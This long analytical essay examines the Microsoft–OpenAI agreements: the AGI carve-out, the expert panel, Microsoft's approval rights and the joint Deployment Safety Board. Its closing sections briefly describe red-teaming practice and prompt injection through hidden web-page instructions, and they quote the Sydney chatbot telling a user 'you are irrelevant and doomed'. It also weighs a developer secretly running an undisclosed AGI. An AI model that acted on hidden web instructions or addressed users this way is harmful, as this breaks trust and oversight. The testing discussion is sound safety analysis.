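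The reports do not reveal whether the companies intended the AGI threshold to rise with the 20% annual increases in what OpenAI owed Microsoft or to stay fixed at $100 billion. Ignoring inflation, the amount owed after *n* increases would be $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ, which is $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. If the threshold rose with that amount, OpenAI's expected profits would have had to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it. If the threshold was fixed, a system could have met the test while OpenAI still owed Microsoft much more.

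Nadella accepted the memo's figures but objected to the suggestion that the return was certain. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, remarked "Not bad" about the $92 billion, Nadella answered that he should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" because Microsoft had taken real risks. The same uncertainty applies to the test, because a target redemption amount is a ceiling and nobody in 2023 knew whether OpenAI would ever earn enough to reach it.

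### What profit measures about danger

A test based on investors' profits fits OpenAI's aim of spreading AGI's wealth quite well. A system that could earn enough to pay those investors in full would have reached roughly the point where the nonprofit was supposed to start receiving everything else. Ending Microsoft's license at that point would have let Microsoft collect its maximum return and then left the technology to the nonprofit.

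The profit test fits the safety aim badly, because profit depends on many things besides a system's capabilities. Suppose a system can do most office work and can also find and exploit flaws in almost any computer network. If only one company has such a system, it can charge high prices and earn $100 billion. If two companies have identical systems and compete, prices may fall close to the cost of running them, and both companies would earn far less. Each system is just as dangerous in the second case, and the danger may even be greater because each company has a reason to release early. Yet under the profit test, the monopolist's system would count as AGI and the competitors' systems might never qualify.

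Precautions can also lower expected profits, so the same system will usually be further from the threshold if its developer refuses risky customers or spends six months on testing. A company could also reach $100 billion in profits with products that nobody considers dangerous, as many have done by selling advertising or phones.

The reported profit test, if it bound the board, also widened Microsoft's license. Under the Charter definition alone, a system that outperformed most workers would have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology. With the profit test, Microsoft would have kept those rights until the system could also earn about $100 billion. Molo told the jury that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. He may have been confusing it with the October 2025 agreement, which plainly did so. But he was partly right if the profit test applied, because the license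 would still have covered some systems that met the Charter's definition of AGI.

The test has some merit as contract drafting. Reuters points out that issuers of catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a disaster, moved from vague triggers to measurements such as the wind speed at a named place. In drug company mergers, a payment often depends on whether the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date. Two sides with opposite interests can accept such a trigger because neither can easily dispute it. A dollar threshold brought the definition of AGI closer to this model, although the word "ability" left some room for dispute. The parties could also have chosen measurable triggers more closely related to danger, such as results on tests of hacking or biological knowledge, but nothing in the reports suggests that they considered this.

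### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, and its negotiations with Microsoft took most of a year. Fortune (2025) described the negotiations as the main obstacle to the restructuring and said they had reportedly caused significant tension. Microsoft could refuse to consent to the restructuring, and OpenAI could, at least in theory, declare AGI.

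Marketing AI Institute's *What Counts as AGI?*, written during the talks, described Microsoft as having rights to OpenAI's models until 2030 or until OpenAI decided that it had achieved AGI. A license that the other party might end at any time is worth much less than one with a fixed end date, even if the chance of an early end is small. If Microsoft's executives saw a 10% chance each year that OpenAI would declare AGI, the chance of keeping the license for five years would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

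The public reports do not establish that OpenAI threatened to declare AGI. Doing so would have been risky, because it would almost certainly have led to a lawsuit and lost OpenAI the approval it was seeking. SoftBank's money also depended on the restructuring, so the clause was more useful to OpenAI as something to trade.

OpenAI's own descriptions of progress toward AGI did little to settle when the clause would apply. In July 2024 it shared with Bloomberg an internal scale of five levels, listed by enlightenedspectator: chatbots, reasoners that solve problems as well as people do, agents that can take actions, innovators that help with invention, and organizations that can do the work of a whole company. None is labeled AGI. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI might arrive at the fourth level, and where a system more intelligent than all humans together would belong. It also noted that researchers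 at Google DeepMind had published a different scale, with no level for doing an organization's work.

A graded scale suits capabilities that develop unevenly, but it works poorly in a contract that needs a single date. If OpenAI had defined AGI as the fifth level, Microsoft could have cited that definition against any earlier declaration. If it had chosen the third level, OpenAI's agents might have put the license in question almost immediately. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that each of the five levels had people who would call it AGI. This was a fair comment on the debate, but because OpenAI's largest contract depended on the term, it also gave Microsoft a good reason to want someone else involved in the decision.

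Nadella dismissed AGI announcements altogether. According to Reuters, in 2025 he called them "benchmark hacking" and proposed measuring success by world economic growth of 10% a year instead. By that standard, AGI was far off. His view suited Microsoft, which would benefit from a late declaration, and an easier standard would have suited OpenAI, though the leaders of both companies may have been sincere.

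On September 11, 2025, the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, a preliminary agreement that gave them 45 days to finalize terms. They announced the result on October 28, two days after that period ended.

### The expert panel

The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI before most of its consequences took effect (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still decided when to begin, and nothing in its announcement lets Microsoft or the panel start the process if OpenAI doesn't declare AGI. Some news coverage didn't distinguish declaration from verification. GeekWire wrote that an independent panel now had to make the declaration, and Ticong wrote that the power to declare AGI would no longer lie solely with OpenAI's board.

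If OpenAI claimed AGI too early, the panel could refuse to confirm it, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its payments. If OpenAI built AGI and did not announce it, the panel would have no declaration to examine. A premature claim was the more expensive mistake for Microsoft, but an unannounced AGI is more worrying for everyone else, since a company might be running a very powerful system internally without outsiders knowing.

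OpenAI might have had several reasons to stay silent about reaching AGI. A declaration would draw government attention and might alarm the public. Competitors would also learn that AGI was possible and roughly how far they were from it. But OpenAI would save money after a successful declaration, so it had a financial incentive to disclose, which is a modest point in the arrangement's favor.

The companies disclosed very little else about the panel. They named no members and did not say who would appoint or pay them, which matters a great deal for a panel they described as independent. If each company had chosen half the members, the panel would have resembled commercial arbitration. If OpenAI had chosen all of them, Microsoft would have gained much less than it appeared to. The announcement also leaves out how many votes a verification needed, what access the experts would have to unreleased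 models, how long they could take, whether either company could appeal, and whether anyone would publish the findings.

The panel's criteria are as unclear as its procedure. The profit test could not have survived in the form The Information reported, which referred to the maximum profits due to the earliest investors. The restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, as GeekWire notes, so there was no longer a maximum to measure. The companies could have kept a fixed $100 billion threshold, gone back to the Charter's wording or written a new definition. AI experts could reasonably assess how well a system performs a range of jobs, but forecasting profits would require accountants and economists.

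Altman soon showed why a formal procedure was needed. In a podcast late in 2025, he said that "we built AGI", adding that people had not really noticed and that it had not changed the world much. A year earlier, such a statement from OpenAI's chief executive could have alarmed Microsoft. It evidently did not count as a declaration, since the companies confirmed in February 2026 that their arrangements were unchanged. In the remarks Reuters collected, neither Altman nor Nadella discusses how the panel would work.

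### What depended on the verdict

Under the new agreement Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. These other terms still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's technology continued "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".
- Azure's exclusive position also continued until AGI. It covered OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.
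- Microsoft's rights to research IP, meaning OpenAI's confidential development methods, ended when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft continued until the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would make them over a longer period.

The announcement mentions the panel in the terms on research IP and revenue but not in the terms on exclusivity. The companies probably meant the same event throughout. If they did not, OpenAI might have argued that exclusivity ended as soon as it declared AGI, before the panel had reached a decision. The contract may define AGI properly, but the public summary does not rule out that argument.

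Reuters puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%, which would come to over $4 billion on the more than $20 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025. A verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have let it keep that money and sell its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The incentive to declare AGI would have been strongest shortly before OpenAI sold shares to the public, because investors would pay more for a company that no longer gave up a fifth of its revenue.

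If AGI had been declared, Microsoft would have lost the payments, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI, which would have kept the money. For every $4 billion that OpenAI no longer paid, Microsoft's stake would gain roughly $1.1 billion in value, leaving Microsoft with a loss of about $2.9 billion a year before taxes and other complications. The restructuring had therefore softened Microsoft's opposition to a declaration without coming close to removing it.

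A large part of Amazon's contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in early 2026 may also have depended on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. If so, declaring AGI might have ended payments to Microsoft and released an investment from Amazon at the same time. It is not clear whether the Amazon deal used the same definition or panel as the Microsoft agreement. If the tests differed, a system could have counted as AGI under the Amazon deal but not under the Microsoft one.

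These incentives would have made a declaration hard for the public to interpret. If OpenAI had announced AGI in 2027, people would have wanted to know whether it had built something that called for new precautions, but they would also have known that it stood to gain billions of dollars a year from the announcement. A credible panel could have resolved that doubt, but only if it explained its reasoning publicly.

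### The joint statement and the April 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, and issued a joint statement with Microsoft to make clear that their own agreement still applied. According to the version published by OpenAI (2026), the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement confirms that a definition existed, four months after the companies had announced the panel, but does not include it.

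The companies also confirmed Microsoft's exclusive license and the revenue share, which they said had always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no context from one request to the next, but Amazon could host some other kinds of service. After the Amazon deal, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was no longer making deals that would end when AGI arrived.

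Two months later, on April 27, the companies changed the existing deal too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the change to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon Web Services, which Microsoft thought might violate their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves over a few weeks. The account gives no safety reason for the amendment.

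OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear on Azure first. It would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, which had been 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder.

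This announcement mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel. Readers inferred from it that the AGI condition had ended. Willison wrote that, "as far as I can tell", the phrase about technology progress meant the AGI clause was dead, and added that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The Decoder and GeekWire both reported the end of the clause as a fact. GeekWire wrote that the clause could have cut Microsoft off from future models, but that description better fits the terms before October 2025, because the October agreement had already secured Microsoft's access to models through 2032.

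The commentators are right about most of the terms. Exclusivity had already ended for both the license and Azure, so AGI could no longer end it. The revenue share now had a fixed end year and a cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" almost certainly means that AGI would not stop the payments.

Research IP is the exception, because the April announcement refers only to "models and products." The unpublished amendment may have either removed or kept the panel's role in ending Microsoft's rights to that research. If the role remains, an AGI declaration could still cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's confidential methods a few years early. This would matter much less than the original clause did, but for anyone worried about the spread of AGI know-how, those methods may be as important as the models.

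The cap partly compensated OpenAI for losing the chance to stop paying early. GeekWire's trial coverage cited a May report by The Information that the companies had set the cap at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI's payments would reach that amount after $190 billion in revenue. The reports do not make clear which payments count toward the cap. If only payments for 2026 to 2030 count, the cap would save OpenAI money only if its revenue averaged more than $38 billion a year over that period.

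The amendment removed OpenAI's main financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft's main reason to deny it, so any future public announcement should be easier to believe. It also left outside experts with little or no contractual role in checking such a claim, and removed a financial reason for OpenAI to disclose an AGI it might prefer to keep secret.

No clearly new change to these terms had appeared by late October 2026. In June, when OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) still described Microsoft as receiving a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again" to end Microsoft's exclusive access. They had announced that change in April, so this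 was probably a late account of the same amendment. On October 28, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI had generated $10 billion in revenue for Microsoft in the three months to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. If OpenAI goes public, US securities rules will generally require it to file its most important contracts, with some redactions, so the definition that the panel was supposed to apply may become public.

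## Microsoft's approval rights over mergers, open release and major decisions

The AGI carve-out limited what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology, but other terms constrained OpenAI. Several gave Microsoft an approval right, which let it block a decision by withholding consent. Another reportedly let Microsoft withdraw from the deal if OpenAI changed its chief executive.

### Amodei's objection in 2019

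In the spring of 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, the Charter's pledge to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone.

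Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told this story in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an article about whether Altman can be trusted. Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article. Amodei thought the provision had betrayed 80% of the Charter. When he challenged Altman about it, Altman told him the contract contained no such provision. Amodei read the text aloud and eventually had a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

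Amodei has an obvious interest in how people see Altman, so his account of the argument needs some caution. There is much stronger evidence for the provision itself. The internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, dated the same month, lists any merger among the "Major Decisions" requiring approval, so Amodei was right about the contract. Altman may not have known about the provision, since merger approvals are routine in investment documents and a chief executive can miss one. But this one contradicted the first item on a list he had accepted, and somebody on OpenAI's side should have noticed.

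### How the vote worked

Microsoft's approval right came from the limited partnership agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit company. Limited partners contribute money or property but don't run the business. According to GeekWire, a major decision needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies that the others had contributed about $176 million combined.

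Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about these rights, said that every limited partner had them. AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights*, a summary of a report in The Verge, cites this as evidence that Microsoft's position was less special than Musk claimed. Wetter was formally right, but Microsoft held 85% of the votes and could pass or block any proposal on its own. The other partners' rights could affect the result only if Microsoft abstained.

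AIChief puts Microsoft's share of the investment at over 90%, and Wetter accepted a figure of 98% in other testimony. These figures probably refer to different dates. If the other partners' investment had stayed at $176 million, Microsoft's share would have been about 94% once it had invested $3 billion and almost 99% at $13 billion.

OpenAI's nonprofit was also a limited partner, according to a deposition that Lopatto and Field (2026) covered for The Verge, so Microsoft could outvote it. If the nonprofit's $60.8 million contribution of intellectual property counted toward the vote, it had about 5%. Holden Karnofsky, then a director, had objected during the conversion that the company was severely undervaluing the nonprofit, according to the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes. His objection was about money, but a higher valuation could also have deprived Microsoft of its veto. The contribution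 would have had to be valued at roughly $885 million to bring Microsoft's share down to half.

The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and decided what to propose. Microsoft could use this vote only to accept or refuse those proposals, though refusing was enough to stop a merger.

### Could OpenAI still have helped a rival?

Neither part of the Charter's pledge, to stop competing and to start assisting, strictly requires a merger. OpenAI could have stopped competing without Microsoft's approval because, as the British regulator found, it alone decided which models to develop. It could have cancelled its next training run and reassigned its researchers. Stopping is probably the more valuable part of the pledge, since the pledge was meant to prevent a race.

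OpenAI could also have given some help on its own authority, such as sharing test results, explaining its safety methods or letting staff join the other project. Handing over models would have been much harder once Microsoft had an exclusive license. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so OpenAI would have been assisting before anyone had AGI. Its best models and methods would still have been pre-AGI technology, which the exclusive license covered. If the leading project had been Google's, OpenAI would have been giving a Microsoft competitor rights it had promised not to give. It could hardly have lent Google the computers it used either, because Microsoft owned them.

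The exclusive license was therefore at least as large an obstacle as the merger provision that alarmed Amodei. He may have had less reason to worry about the license in June 2019, since GeekWire describes that year's license only as commercial, and news of an exclusive license to GPT-3 came in September 2020.

OpenAI could have usefully helped some rivals only by merging with them fully. A small lab with a promising method, for example, might have needed OpenAI's staff, money and computing contracts under one management. OpenAI had accepted in 2019 that such a merger might leave its investors with nothing. Investors facing that outcome would be the most likely to refuse a merger, and the partnership agreement let one of them, Microsoft, decide whether it went ahead.

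All of OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing that the company's duty to its mission came first, but they had not promised to vote for whatever the mission required. Limited partners can usually vote in their own interest. OpenAI might have cited this agreement if Microsoft had tried to block a merger the Charter called for. A court might then have stopped Microsoft, but OpenAI could not have counted on that or on a quick ruling.

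Microsoft might well have agreed, but it would probably have asked for a stake in the merged company or a license to its models in return. That would have turned an emergency measure into an ordinary business negotiation. A delay as long as the 2025 restructuring talks would have used up about half of the Charter's two-year window.

Even if OpenAI had successfully withdrawn from the race, Microsoft might have stayed in it with OpenAI's existing models, unless some other term prevented this. OpenAI could not have planned for this when it wrote the Charter in 2018, because it had no such partner yet.

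A merger veto can also prevent a bad merger. Brockman told the jury that in early 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of a billion dollars a year and a requirement that the work be secret, Lopatto and Field reported. Microsoft could have blocked a similar offer made after 2019. But OpenAI's board could have refused it too, so Microsoft's veto would have mattered only if the board had wanted to accept.

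Nobody has tested the pledge. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", referring to the development of superintelligence. Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing and start cooperating. That conclusion seems premature, because the clause also requires a particular project that shares OpenAI's values and is ahead of it, and a general statement about progress doesn't identify one. But Altman's post shows how easily the condition could go unexamined, since the Charter doesn't assign anyone to check whether a rival has come close enough, and OpenAI has a strong commercial reason not to check.

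The October 2025 restructuring probably weakened Microsoft's veto. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company afterward, and a stake of that size cannot normally block a merger in a shareholder vote. The companies may have written a separate approval right into their new agreement, but neither has published one.

### What Microsoft did with its approval

The other major decisions on the list, such as dissolving the company or paying out money to partners, could also matter for safety. A board that concluded the company was too dangerous to continue could stop its research but could not formally dissolve it without Microsoft's approval. As written, the term on payments also covered money going to the nonprofit, which might have wanted it to pay staff who could check the company's work.

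The June 2019 memo shows that Microsoft had the right to approve major decisions from its first investment, although summaries of the court record have dated that right to the 2023 agreement. The 2023 agreement may have restated or widened it. Nadella's testimony about decisions affecting commercialization would be consistent with a wider right.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its 2025 restructuring, the best-documented case in which the right mattered. GeekWire's account of the talks is mostly about price. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably suited Microsoft because it was exchanging a claim on profits for shares. A hypothetical $60 billion claim would be 34% of a company worth $177 billion but only 17% of one worth $353 billion. The preliminary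 agreement in September set Microsoft's share at 32.5%, before new investors reduced it.

Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, which had let it take the work before OpenAI offered it to anyone else. There is no sign in the public record of these talks that Microsoft withheld its approval to obtain more testing or a slower release. It used its approval right much as any large investor would. This is the best evidence of how Microsoft would have treated a request to merge with a rival, though it does not prove that Microsoft was indifferent to safety.

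### Replacing the chief executive

The evidence for two further terms is weaker and comes from a secondhand account of a footnote in a January 2026 court filing. The 2019 agreement reportedly let Microsoft terminate the deal if OpenAI replaced its chief executive, and the 2021 agreement reportedly gave Microsoft a veto over open-sourcing OpenAI's technology. GeekWire's article, based on more than 200 court documents, mentions neither term.

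A right to terminate would have left OpenAI's board free to fire Altman, but doing so would have risked losing Microsoft, the company's exclusive cloud provider and the source of most of its capital. Investors in private funds often ask for similar protection because they are backing particular managers and want a way out if those managers leave. Microsoft could reasonably have felt the same about Altman in 2019, when OpenAI had no significant product and he had been its full-time chief executive for only a few months.

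Replacing the chief executive was the nonprofit board's strongest safety power. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot supervise every training run, so they rely on the chief executive to do it. If they stop trusting that person, they can ask for more information or appoint someone else. A penalty for replacing the chief executive would have been a greater threat to oversight than the merger veto, because boards have to consider changing their chief executive far more often than giving their company to a rival.

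The penalty's strength depends on details that are not public, such as whether it applied to a resignation and how long Microsoft had to keep supplying computers. It may also have lapsed under later agreements. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff, and GeekWire's detailed account of that weekend does not mention terminating the contracts. By then, termination would also have hurt Microsoft badly because its own products ran on OpenAI's models, so the threat would have been much less credible than in 2019.

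### Open release

Open-sourcing a model, in the loose sense common in AI, means publishing its weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People who use the term more strictly call such a model "open-weight" unless the developer also publishes its training code and data. Publication is irreversible. A company that sells access through an API can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with copies on other people's computers.

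Altman blurred this distinction when he defended the GPT-3 license to Musk in October 2020. According to the exhibit list reproduced by techyes, his example of OpenAI's freedom to release its own work was API access for everyone, which is a paid service. Musk replied that it was unwise to be, or appear to be, hypocritical, and added, "At least change the name."

An exclusive license restricts open release even without a separate veto. Publishing a model under an open license gives everyone, including Amazon and Google, permission to use it, and OpenAI had promised Microsoft not to give others that permission. For models covered by the exclusive license, the reported 2021 veto may only have made this restriction explicit. It would have mattered more for technology the license didn't cover.

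OpenAI was willing to make concessions during the 2021 negotiations. In February, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The deal closed the next month. If OpenAI gave up some control over open release in those weeks, it may not have resisted much.

#### OpenAI's own doubts about openness

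By 2021 OpenAI's leaders had been doubtful about openness for years. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab DeepMind, complained to Musk about people "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", which he considered "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. He answered "Yup" when Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment.

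Competition was another argument against openness. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He wrote that publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale. OpenAI therefore already had both safety and competitive reasons to keep models closed when Microsoft acquired its reported veto, so it is hard to say which models, if any, stayed closed because of the veto.

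#### Caution or commerce

Requiring a second company's consent can make a mistaken release much less likely. Suppose again that each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If both must agree and their errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 10% to 1% (0.1²). The real improvement would be smaller because both companies would mostly be reading OpenAI's test results. A second opinion is still worth having before a step that nobody can undo.

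Microsoft's commercial interest would lead it to consider whether a release would reduce its sales, while the calculation assumes it would consider whether the model is safe. Microsoft would have a good reason to refuse if OpenAI wanted to publish a small, harmless translation model that competed with a Microsoft service. OpenAI might also want to publish a specialized biology model that has few customers but could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Microsoft would lose almost no sales by agreeing, although its lawyers would worry about its reputation and possible liability.

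Needless refusals to approve an open release also hurt safety, because researchers outside the big companies rely on open weights to study how models work internally and to test safeguards. The harm is probably small, since other developers publish plenty of models these researchers can study.

Even if Microsoft had a veto over open releases, OpenAI still published its speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022 and two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Either Microsoft agreed to these releases or its veto did not cover them.

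#### The October 2025 permission

According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure their partnership* (2025), the October 2025 agreement gave OpenAI the freedom to release open-weight models. The companies would probably not have listed this as a gain if OpenAI had always been free to do it, so the change is some indirect evidence for the reported veto.

The permission covers only models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The companies have not published the criteria or named anyone to apply them. The phrase most likely means a ceiling on capability, which would let OpenAI publish weaker models but not its most capable ones. That would suit Microsoft, which sells access to the most capable models. But the phrase could also mean a minimum standard, perhaps to keep the companies' names off poor products.

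If the capability criteria for open models set a ceiling, their value for safety depends on how the companies measure capability. They might require an open model to be a generation behind the best one OpenAI sells. That would protect Microsoft's revenue, but the limit would rise with every new release, and within a few years OpenAI could publish a model that would once have been too dangerous. A fixed limit based on tests of hacking or biological knowledge would avoid this problem, but it would also let OpenAI publish a model that was excellent at office work and had little ability to cause harm, which Microsoft would presumably dislike.

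For everyone outside the two companies, a secret standard is only a modest improvement on a veto that Microsoft could use for any reason, and a published standard would have been better. OpenAI no longer has to bargain over each release, so Microsoft has fewer chances to demand something in return, but also fewer chances to notice a danger that OpenAI has missed.

The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, which weakened its grounds for objecting to others receiving the same rights. It is unclear whether the capability criteria still apply after the amendment.

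### Microsoft's staff inside OpenAI

According to Piedmont Exedra's report on Nadella's testimony, Microsoft had the right to embed 20 employees at OpenAI at first, and the limit was to become one for every ten OpenAI employees.

These employees could make the approval rights more useful, because Microsoft would be better informed when voting on a merger or an open release if some of its own engineers had worked with the models.

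The right also spread OpenAI's methods to a second company. If OpenAI had ever stood down in favor of a safer project under the merge-and-assist clause, several hundred Microsoft employees might have understood how to continue its work, and Microsoft could have remained a well-informed competitor to that project. It is not known how many people Microsoft sent.

### Microsoft's answer: technology without control

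Nadella told the jury that Microsoft's agreements gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to RCPmag's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers challenged this distinction throughout the trial. Wetter had said about the board in his deposition, "We have no role, to be super clear."

This is a mostly fair description of the contracts. A veto over mergers does not let Microsoft choose research projects or set release dates. AIChief adds that Microsoft received less control for its money than Musk had wanted for himself. In September 2017 Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The comparison is a good answer to Musk, but it does little to show whether Microsoft's rights were compatible with OpenAI's mission.

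Nadella's answer is weak because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's operations without any contractual right to do so. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's applied work and partnerships in 2022, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her the target was important for securing Microsoft's continued investment. OpenAI responded by hiring more sales staff and building up its business with companies. In January 2023, when Altman asked whether Nadella had a preference about when to start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella replied that sooner was best. Microsoft had this influence because OpenAI needed the next $10 billion, and everyone involved knew Microsoft would provide it.

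In October 2020, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, according to meeting notes cited in a court order that GeekWire describes. Nadella said they needed to give some thought to Musk's view.

### Are such rights usual?

Most of Microsoft's rights over major decisions are standard. Investors in private companies routinely ask for a say over mergers, dissolution and payouts, because any of these could wipe out their investment. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, to varying degrees. Microsoft was therefore not alone in asking for influence along with its shares, but three deals, two of them with the same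 developer, are too few to establish what is normal, and they don't show that a penalty for replacing the chief executive is standard.

OpenAI differed from an ordinary startup mainly because it had already promised to hand itself over to a competitor if the public good required it. It could have asked Microsoft for a narrow exception to the veto for mergers that the nonprofit's board approved under the Charter. Amodei's list suggests that he expected some protection of this kind, but accounts of the 2019 deal don't mention one.

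## The joint Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 test in India

The Deployment Safety Board is the only known arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI whose stated purpose was safety. Microsoft's license and approval rights also affected safety, but they were commercial terms. The companies set up the board in 2021 to review frontier models, the most capable of their day, before release. In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested a new model on the public without completing the board's review. An OpenAI director and a senior OpenAI executive came to believe that Altman had misreported what the safety board had approved or what it needed to see.

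### How a review worked

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, after the British government had asked about its safety policies. The process had four steps:

1. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needed a review. The review had to come before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably meant its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.
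2. Staff tested the model and wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. Where appropriate, the evidence included evaluations by third parties and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.
3. The board reviewed this evidence. Its work included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a new model can do, which its developers often don't know when they finish training it.
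4. Microsoft then ran its own review of the product that used the model, to check that the safeguards it had added were working.

The product review was necessary because a model can behave quite differently inside a product. A filter in a search engine might block a dangerous answer that the model would give on its own. But connecting the model to the web also exposes it to instructions hidden in web pages, an attack that tests of the model alone would miss.

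Microsoft also explained that its testers repeat the same attack many times because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will miss the problem 95% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The reliability of a review therefore depends on the testing behind it, and a team short of time can miss a problem and honestly report that it found nothing.

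In principle, capability thresholds were a much better safety tool than the AGI carve-out. They could apply to a dangerous model that was far from AGI, and they covered OpenAI's releases as well as Microsoft's. The arrangement also resembled the "second key" that Altman had proposed in 2015 for releasing dangerous technology. But the companies did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which models should have triggered a review. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, but its description of the process named no others and gave no example of a release the board had delayed.

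### Members, veto and legal force

Microsoft's description of the process does not identify the joint board's members or explain how they reached decisions. It does name the leaders of a separate internal body, the Responsible AI Council, which Brad Smith chaired with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The joint board's membership matters because people responsible for launching a product are badly placed to judge whether it should wait. A board made up mostly of product executives would have provided a much weaker review than one made up mostly of safety researchers.

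It is also unclear whether either company could veto a release. Microsoft called the arrangement a "review process", which could mean anything from binding approval to advice. People around OpenAI spoke of it as approval. Altman reportedly told directors that the joint body had approved certain features, and The New Yorker described the review that Microsoft failed to complete in India as "required". Staff evidently expected a release to wait for a favorable decision, but that doesn't establish whether an objection from one company's members would have blocked the other's release.

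The board's legal status is just as uncertain. The companies revised their agreements in March 2021, the year they established the board, so they may have written it into the contract. But Microsoft described it as a step the companies had taken "well ahead of regulation or external commitments", which sounds more like a joint policy. The 2019 contract can't settle the question because it predates the board.

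One later dispute concerned whether OpenAI's lawyers thought a model could skip the board. That suggests a written rule of some kind, since a lawyer would otherwise have had little to interpret. If Microsoft had broken a contract term, OpenAI could have asked a court for damages or an order to stop, but it could have done little more than complain about a breach of a shared policy.

### The test in India

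In November 2022 Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that the test also included Indonesia. On November 23, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of the chatbot's replies on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed".

Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled what other users encountered in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing.

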